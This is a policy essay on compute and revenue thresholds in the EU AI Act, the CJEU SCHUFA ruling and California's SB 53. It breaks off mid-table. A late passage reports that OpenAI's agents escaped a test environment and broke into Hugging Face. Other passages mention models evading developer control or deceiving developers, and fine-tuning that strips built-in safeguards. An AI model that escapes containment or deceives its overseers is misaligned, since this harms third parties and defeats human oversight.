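The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA could argue that it made no decisions, and a bank could argue that its employee made them. If both were right, the restriction would apply to neither.

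The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. A preparatory act can therefore count as a decision, as Lölfing and Boardman stress in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read the GDPR's restriction as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits such scoring.

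This reading limits the use of token human review to avoid the rule, because it depends on what people do with a score, not on their formal role. If courts apply it to hiring, an employer could not avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve every recommendation. An authority could check how often the recruiter's final decisions differed from the software's recommendations. The table applies the three tests to one hiring score, assuming for the last column that the court's reasoning extends to hiring.

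| How the employer uses the score | New York: audit due? | Colorado: duties from 2027? | GDPR: automated decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software alone rejects the lowest half | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The score counts for 40% and two human ratings for 30% each | Yes | Yes | Depends on how often the score settles the result |
| The score and the two ratings count for a third each | No | Yes | Depends on how often the score settles the result |
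| A recruiter reads every CV but almost always follows the score | The employer can argue that it is not | Yes | Probably |

The European court's test is less certain than New York's. An employer in New York can tell whether the rule applies by looking at its own weights, which is partly why the rule is easy to evade. The European court set no percentage for when a lender draws strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so another case could turn out differently on different evidence. The same score might be an automated decision when one bank uses it and not when another does.

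This is especially awkward for the company that produces the score, because its legal position depends on customers' decisions, which it may never see. It could ask customers in the contract not to rely too heavily on the score, but would struggle to check whether they complied. An employer might tell recruiters to reject one recommendation in ten to prove their independence. That would improve the employer's statistics, but applicants would be no better off if the recruiters chose those cases at random.

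## The EU threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models

The EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models mainly on the basis of how much computation went into training them. The developer knows this amount, and customers cannot change it. A credit agency's legal position, by contrast, depends on how banks use its scores.

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute, both counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to identify models with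 "systemic risk".

### A presumption that the provider can contest

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

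A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider can support this argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is not finished. It cannot use safeguards as support, because the Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must manage. The provider must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

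The presumption of high-impact capabilities should become easier to rebut over time for a model just above the threshold. The Commission says that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, since the most advanced models keep improving. A company that trains a mediocre chatbot with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore point out how far the chatbot is behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on the company, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

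The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the training data and compute, test results, the model's autonomy and tools, and its number of users in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

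Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, without waiting for legislators to amend the AI Act.

The provider of a model above the threshold has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises. Until a harmonised standard exists, it can show compliance by following a code of practice. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the current code.

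The European Commission can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also demand access to a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

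### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model learns from text divided into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

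C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The Commission gives this formula for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models have a *mixture-of-experts* design and use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, P should be the number of active parameters. The table applies the formula to developers' published figures.

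| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total. Using that total to estimate training compute would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold.

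The estimates leave out later training stages, but they still show that training compute is only loosely related to capability. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although V3 took less than a tenth of the computation to train. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is much more capable than either model and is also below the threshold by this estimate.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

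It is hard to know how many models have crossed the threshold because leading American developers rarely publish the numbers needed for the formula. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance publisher, reported that the database of the research group Epoch AI showed 12 notable models above the threshold in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count at more than 30. The count is unlikely to have risen that much in a month, so the two figures probably cover different sets of models.

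### Which operations count

According to the guidelines, providers should generally count toward the threshold all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Besides the main training run, this includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. If it builds on the parameters of an earlier model, it must also count the computation used to train that model.

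When a provider counts the operations used to train a model, it can leave out tests that do not improve the model and failed experiments that only taught its staff something. It can also leave out the operations used to generate synthetic data that anyone can obtain, because such data may be indistinguishable from the rest of the internet.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their use of compute, but a developer that wants to avoid the duties has some room to choose favourable assumptions.

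### Changing somebody else's model

Companies often adapt a model that another company has trained. In the Commission's view, the company adapting the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, one sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

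If a developer adapting a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

A company or person who adapts an ordinary model and crosses this line has to document only their own changes and data. If the original model has systemic risk, they take on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently be large enough to cross the line.

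The Commission chose a proportion because training a large model on a given amount of extra text takes more computation than training a small one. That is a good reason, but dangerous changes can take very little computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on AI models in use, finds that fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model itself. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on ten million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or two millionths of the threshold set by the one-third rule. The rule is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat whoever made such a change as a provider if the change in risk were significant. However, it would first have to find out about the change.

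The rule also leaves a gap when two unconnected companies each do part of the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and publishes it, and the other adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. A single company that did all the training would have to notify the Commission. Neither of these companies does, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The first company could not avoid notification by hiring a contractor for the second stage, because work done on a provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

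### A small model taught by a large one

*Distillation* means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire abilities that would have taken much more computation to develop from scratch. Under the guidelines, the student's provider must count the computation used to generate private training examples, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

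Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. It then trains a student model with 20 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Generating the teacher's tokens adds 4 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter per token, since generation requires no backward calculation. The student's total is 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold.

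The guidelines are less clear when the same company makes both models. They list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, and they treat a company's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. An authority could therefore argue that the student shares the teacher's classification. But the student in this example has its own pre-training run, and the annex to the guidelines excludes the teacher's compute even if the two are the same model.

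A developer could combine this gap with the rules on market placement. If only its staff in San Francisco use the teacher, the teacher may never reach the EU market, and Europeans would get a student below the threshold. This would not necessarily be avoision, since companies distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run. The student will also usually be weaker than its teacher, and so less hazardous.

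### More computation at the time of use

A model can also perform better if it computes for longer when answering a question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or making a hundred attempts and keeping the best. With 40 billion active parameters, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^13 operations and one of 50,000 tokens about 4 × 10^15. Neither figure affects the model's legal status, because the Act counts only computation used to improve the model before deployment.

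*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* lists longer computation among four ways to build a powerful model below a threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model. Only longer computation needs no extra training.

Ansari suggests that a model that computes for longer when used might need only 10^24 training operations to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. He does not measure this hundredfold saving, which probably varies widely between tasks. Making many attempts helps most where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding.

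No training threshold could fully solve this problem, because customers often decide how long a model runs and which tools it can use. Designation works better here because the Commission can take a model's autonomy and tools into account.

### Six times cheaper each year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows what this would mean for a model exactly at the threshold. It assumes that H100 chips run at half their peak speed and cost $2 an hour to rent throughout.

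| Cost of the same capability | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Chip hours | 5.6 million | 0.9 million | 0.16 million |
| Rent for the chips | $11 million | $1.9 million | $0.3 million |

After two years, a developer could match the model using less than 3% of the threshold, only just above the much lower cutoff for counting as general-purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). At the same rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with fewer than 10^25 operations within five months.

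The sixfold figure is an estimate from benchmark scores, so progress on a particular dangerous ability could be faster or slower. The rent covers only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments.

Whether the table reveals a gap depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, that ability is as dangerous in a model that costs $0.3 million as in one that costs $11 million, and the threshold should fall every year. But the Act is aimed at the *most advanced* models, and a model that only matches the capability of two years ago is no longer one of them. On that view the threshold should rise. The European Commission gives another reason to raise it in its 2024 Q&A, which is that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for fake images, which people can learn to distrust,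 but less so for pathogens.

### Checking the figure

Providers estimate their own training compute. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking whether reported compute is accurate or whether a company has disclosed all its training runs.

Partial checks are possible. An authority could estimate the number of operations from cloud companies' billing records of chip hours. Ansari also describes software that recognised AI training from its power and network use with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer that disguises its work, and it performs less well when training is spread over several cloud companies. H100 chips contain counters for the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults,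 not to resist tampering.

A large company would still struggle to hide a run of this size, because many employees would know about it and there would be invoices for the chips and electricity. The company could more plausibly report a low figure by choosing convenient assumptions about which operations count.

### Reach and interaction

Even a perfect measure of capability would miss some systemic harms. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare the AI Act with financial regulation, where systemic risk concerns how one failure spreads to other institutions. A small model built into critical infrastructure could do more widespread damage than a very large one that hardly anybody uses. If several banks use models trained on similar data, those models might all make the same mistake in a crisis, even if none is near the threshold.

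The AI Act has other rules for some of these cases. For instance, Annex III covers certain systems in critical infrastructure whatever their size. But those rules apply to each system separately, so they are poorly suited to failures caused by many institutions using similar models. Hacker and colleagues also question why large-scale discrimination should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from the most advanced models. The Commission can consider the number of users when it designates a model, but only to show that the model's impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones.

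### The case for a first filter

The standard defence of compute thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a developer needs. More capable models tend to use more training compute, a developer can estimate the amount before training, and outsiders can at least partly verify it.

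Belfield adds that if governments wait until they know a model's abilities, somebody may already have misused or stolen the model. A threshold also spares small developers, because a company that can pay for a huge training run can usually pay for compliance.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and fast-changing, and that thresholds in their current form are shortsighted. Later work has moved towards a compromise. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes keeping thresholds and closing their gaps, and Ansari describes them as useful for initial screening but insufficient alone.

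This defence suits the light duty to notify better than the rest of the EU rule, because the full duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, before the Commission has examined it. By itself, the filter also corrects only the mistake of including harmless models, whose providers have good reason to ask for an exemption. Providers of dangerous models below the threshold have no reason to come forward.

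The claim about small developers is also out of date. Belfield assumed that leading training runs would soon cost billions of dollars and that only a few companies could afford them. That may hold for the very largest runs, but a well-funded start-up can afford $11 million of chip time. Belfield acknowledged that significant improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling, and algorithms have since improved significantly.

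### Whether to move the line

The threshold dates from 2023, when few models besides GPT-4 had exceeded it. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

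The official text still set the threshold at 10^25 operations in late July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. By early December, the Commission appeared to have neither announced a new figure nor designated any model below the threshold.

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 burdens the Commission too. More models will exceed it each year, and each brings a notification and perhaps a request for an exemption. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Evaluating unremarkable models just above the threshold leaves them less time for stronger ones.

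Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it regularly. The higher threshold would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer close to the frontier. But it would also exclude some models that are close to it, since Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Commission could then apply the duties to those models only by showing that they have high-impact capabilities or by designating them, and it ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities for 2026.

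## US state laws: 10^26 operations plus revenue

American states that regulate the most powerful models use a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's and apply most duties only to companies with large revenues. A leading model can therefore fall outside these laws, as some of Anthropic's do according to training figures the company disclosed in December 2026.

### From a federal order to three state laws

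President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold was about five times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4 and was aimed at the next generation of models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislators had already borrowed the 10^26 figure for SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, that bill would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, later introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that covers only developers. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

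New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days, and CSIS notes that it lacks California's whistleblower protections. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

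### Who is covered

SB 53 has three main definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
- A *frontier developer* is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.
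- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, so it knows early whether it qualifies. The status is permanent, so a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 is still a frontier developer in 2030, even if all its later models are small. Whether the company counts as "large" depends on revenue and can change every January.

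The table shows which duties follow.

| Duty | Which developers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | Large | Continuously, for the company's frontier models |
| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All | On release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | Large | On the same releases |
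| Send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | After an incident involving one of the company's frontier models |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All | Continuously |

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

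SB 53 covers models that a company never releases, while the EU's AI Act may or may not cover them. A large developer's framework must address the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review its safeguards both before using a model extensively in-house and before releasing it. Outsiders will learn little from the summaries sent to the state because the act exempts those summaries from California's public records law.

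### Why legislators added revenue

In the act's findings, the California legislature wrote that it wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A compute threshold alone would not have done this, because a small company can raise enough money for a large training run. A July 2025 committee analysis for the State Assembly gives protecting smaller start-ups as the reason for the revenue test.

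According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Revenue is useful as a trigger because accountants already calculate it and no sensible company would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. It indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a very poor measure of hazard. The act counts all revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained one very large model would be a large frontier developer.

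The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that most of the act's requirements apply only when both tests are met, and that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. That was roughly what the legislature intended, provided those few models were the most capable.

### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) undermined that assumption. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his article of 4 December is mainly about whether companies could use a measure of how well models predict text to agree on limits to AI development. He also disclosed that Anthropic had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

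The figure's legal effect depends on which stages of training Anthropic counted. Developers often quote compute for only the first and longest stage, but SB 53 also counts the later ones. According to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. On that point, Anthropic's count matches the statute.

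SB 53 does not specify whether the computation used to generate private training text counts toward the total, although the EU does count it. The law also does not mention distillation, so a student model's total probably excludes the operations used to train its teacher. If Anthropic used either method heavily, the statutory total for some of its models could depend on how a court interprets the word "training".

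Outsiders had guessed much higher figures. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov recalls his own estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. With the formula from the previous section, this gives

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26.

He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives

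6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

These models would be frontier models under the act by the first estimate but not by the second. Both estimates rest on indirect evidence such as prices and likely profit margins. A regulator relying on public estimates instead of the company's own figures could easily have misclassified the models.

Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10^26 operations.

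### What lapses and what continues

If he is right, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million. It must then keep a published framework, review it every year and send the state its summaries on internal use. But SB 53 ties these duties to *frontier models*, so they don't cover a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations.

Anthropic would not have to publish a report when it released that model. If the model caused a serious accident, the act would encourage but not require the company to tell the state. Even if the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it could not legally pose a "catastrophic risk", because the definition covers only frontier models.

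The company's own promises could fill part of the gap. The law prohibits a large developer from making materially false statements about its compliance with its framework. If Anthropic's framework covered all its models and the company falsely claimed to have followed it for a small one, the attorney general could argue that it broke the law. But the company could remove the smaller models from the framework if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

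Later training can also bring a model under the act. Suppose Anthropic trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, released it, and then used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The new version would exceed the threshold and need a report before or at release.

New York's amended RAISE Act will have much the same gap because it uses the same kind of definition. In the EU, 7 × 10^25 training operations is seven times the threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with that much compute could therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models while its release required no report in California, where Anthropic is based.

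The gap arose because the technology improved, and nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to escape SB 53. Companies already have a financial reason to use less computation when they can get the same result. The law's duties are also light compared with the cost of a training run, which makes avoision less likely than under a stricter law.

The legislature noted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. It did not mention the possibility that a large company's frontier model might stay below the threshold.

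### Three firms

The two tests produce odd results when a company meets only one of them, or when two companies share the work.

| Company | Its model | Frontier developer? | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: revenue of $40 billion | Among the world's best, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations | No, if it has never begun a larger run | None |
| B: start-up with revenue of $20 million | Trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes, but not a large one | Basic report, incident reports, no false statements |
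| C: revenue of $2 billion | Another company's model of 3 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuned with 10^23 more | Probably not | Probably none |

The act does not apply to Company A, even though A could easily afford to comply and its model may be more dangerous than B's. If A had trained one larger model two years earlier, it would need a framework, but the framework still would not have to cover the new model.

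Company B has to publish little more than its contact details, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. According to Lawfare, this duty applies even before a developer earns any revenue. B doesn't have to publish a risk assessment or explain how it protects the model from theft. Because the act uses the preceding year's revenue, B could earn $3 billion in 2027 and not become a large developer until January 2028.

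Such a start-up is plausible, because a company can raise money from investors long before it earns much from customers. At the chip prices assumed in the previous section, renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations costs about $110 million. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists other indicators of size that would suit such a company better than revenue, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than $1 billion raised for AI development.

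Company C is the hardest case. Its fine-tuned model is a frontier model because the count includes the original training. But a frontier developer must itself have "used" enough computing power, and C used only about a three-thousandth of the total. C would qualify if it were treated as taking over the original developer's operations along with the model, but the legislature can hardly have intended that, because a student who fine-tuned a very large open model on a rented chip would then be a frontier developer too.

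Under the narrower reading, two unconnected companies could each do part of the training and produce a frontier model without either counting as a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule leaves the same gap.

### Affiliates

SB 53's revenue test includes the revenue of all the developer's affiliates, so a rich company cannot avoid the test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that earns nothing. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries.

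An investor that owns a large stake without control is not an affiliate, so a start-up could take billions of dollars and most of its computing power from a large technology company and still count only its own revenue. The definitions section does not explain what "control" means, so the outcome of a dispute might depend on board seats and veto rights.

The act adds up affiliates' revenue but not their training compute. A group could have one subsidiary train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continue with 4 × 10^25. The model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, although neither subsidiary would have exceeded it alone. The attorney general could argue that the first subsidiary initiated a larger run as part of a common plan. That argument seems strong where documents show such a plan, but the legislature could have avoided the question by counting affiliates'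 compute as well as their revenue.

Splitting training from release raises a similar problem. A frontier developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, that is, makes it available to a third party. If one subsidiary trains the model and a sister company sells access to it, the seller may not be a frontier developer. The trainer has deployed the model only if its sister company counts as a third party, and the act does not define "third party".

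### The first year

The California legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 therefore did more to make those frameworks binding than to add new documents, since a large developer must now follow what it has published. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but appears to have announced none by early December 2026.

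Violations may be hard to find. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Compute is also hard to check, because a company that considers its model to be under the threshold does not have to notify anyone or publish its estimate. By contrast, employers in New York at least leave visible evidence when they comply with the hiring law.

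The act's incident rules had their first public test when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. The statute helps explain why, since it counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer can also trigger a report, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

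More training computation would not have changed this result. The act requires a report only after severe harm or a narrow kind of deception, and a near miss can involve neither and still be exactly the kind of incident a regulator needs to know about.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026: *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before release, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026: *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

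Under the same recommendations, the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would remove the compute and revenue tests, so even a two-person company with a chatbot would have to pay for independent testing. The legislature would probably need some threshold to avoid that. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

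The public still does not know how many incidents companies have reported. Individual reports are confidential, and the state's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027.

### Changing the number

California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the three definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the act covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Anthropic's disclosure came four weeks before the deadline and is directly relevant to the department's main task, which is to keep the definition of a frontier model in line with the most advanced models.

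An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the department. Legislators must therefore pass another law to change the threshold, while the European Commission can change its own by delegated act.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably bring Anthropic's leading models back under the act, but it would not fix the problem for long. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. The change would add little burden for small companies, because the revenue test would still protect them from the heavier duties. A low compute threshold is therefore easier to defend in California than in the EU, where a start-up that crosses the threshold takes on the full set of duties.

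### Too narrow or too abrupt

Critics who want more protection object mainly to the compromises. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes how the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener now thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

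Brookings reports critics' objection that the thresholds create a regulatory cliff. A frontier developer with revenue of $499 million does not have to write a framework, while one with $501 million has the full set of duties. This jump in duties is real but smaller than the EU's, since a company below the line still has to report incidents and one above it chooses most of its own safety measures. A fast-growing company would also reach the line within months, whatever the exact figure.

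AEI defends the general approach, arguing that disclosure suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. On that view, a crude trigger is tolerable at first. It works less well once it misses some of the most advanced models, because the state then collects evidence about the wrong set of models.

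### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could eliminate the state thresholds by replacing them. In June 2025, when California's expert group published its report, federal legislators were considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. The following month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

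In November 2026 Newsom was still asking Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. It also requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that serves the act's purposes.

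A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further would lock in its compute threshold nationwide. If better algorithms then made the 10^26 threshold obsolete, California could no longer lower it on its own and would have to wait for Congress to do so.

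## Other ways to set the trigger

Three months before California enacted SB 53, the state's expert group advised against relying on training compute alone. It also had doubts about tests based on ordinary measures of company size, such as revenue. SB 53 uses both training compute and revenue. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorts the possible thresholds into four types and gives an example of each from another field.

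| Type | What the law could measure in AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company's size | American firms with at most ten employees are partly exempt from keeping logs of work injuries |
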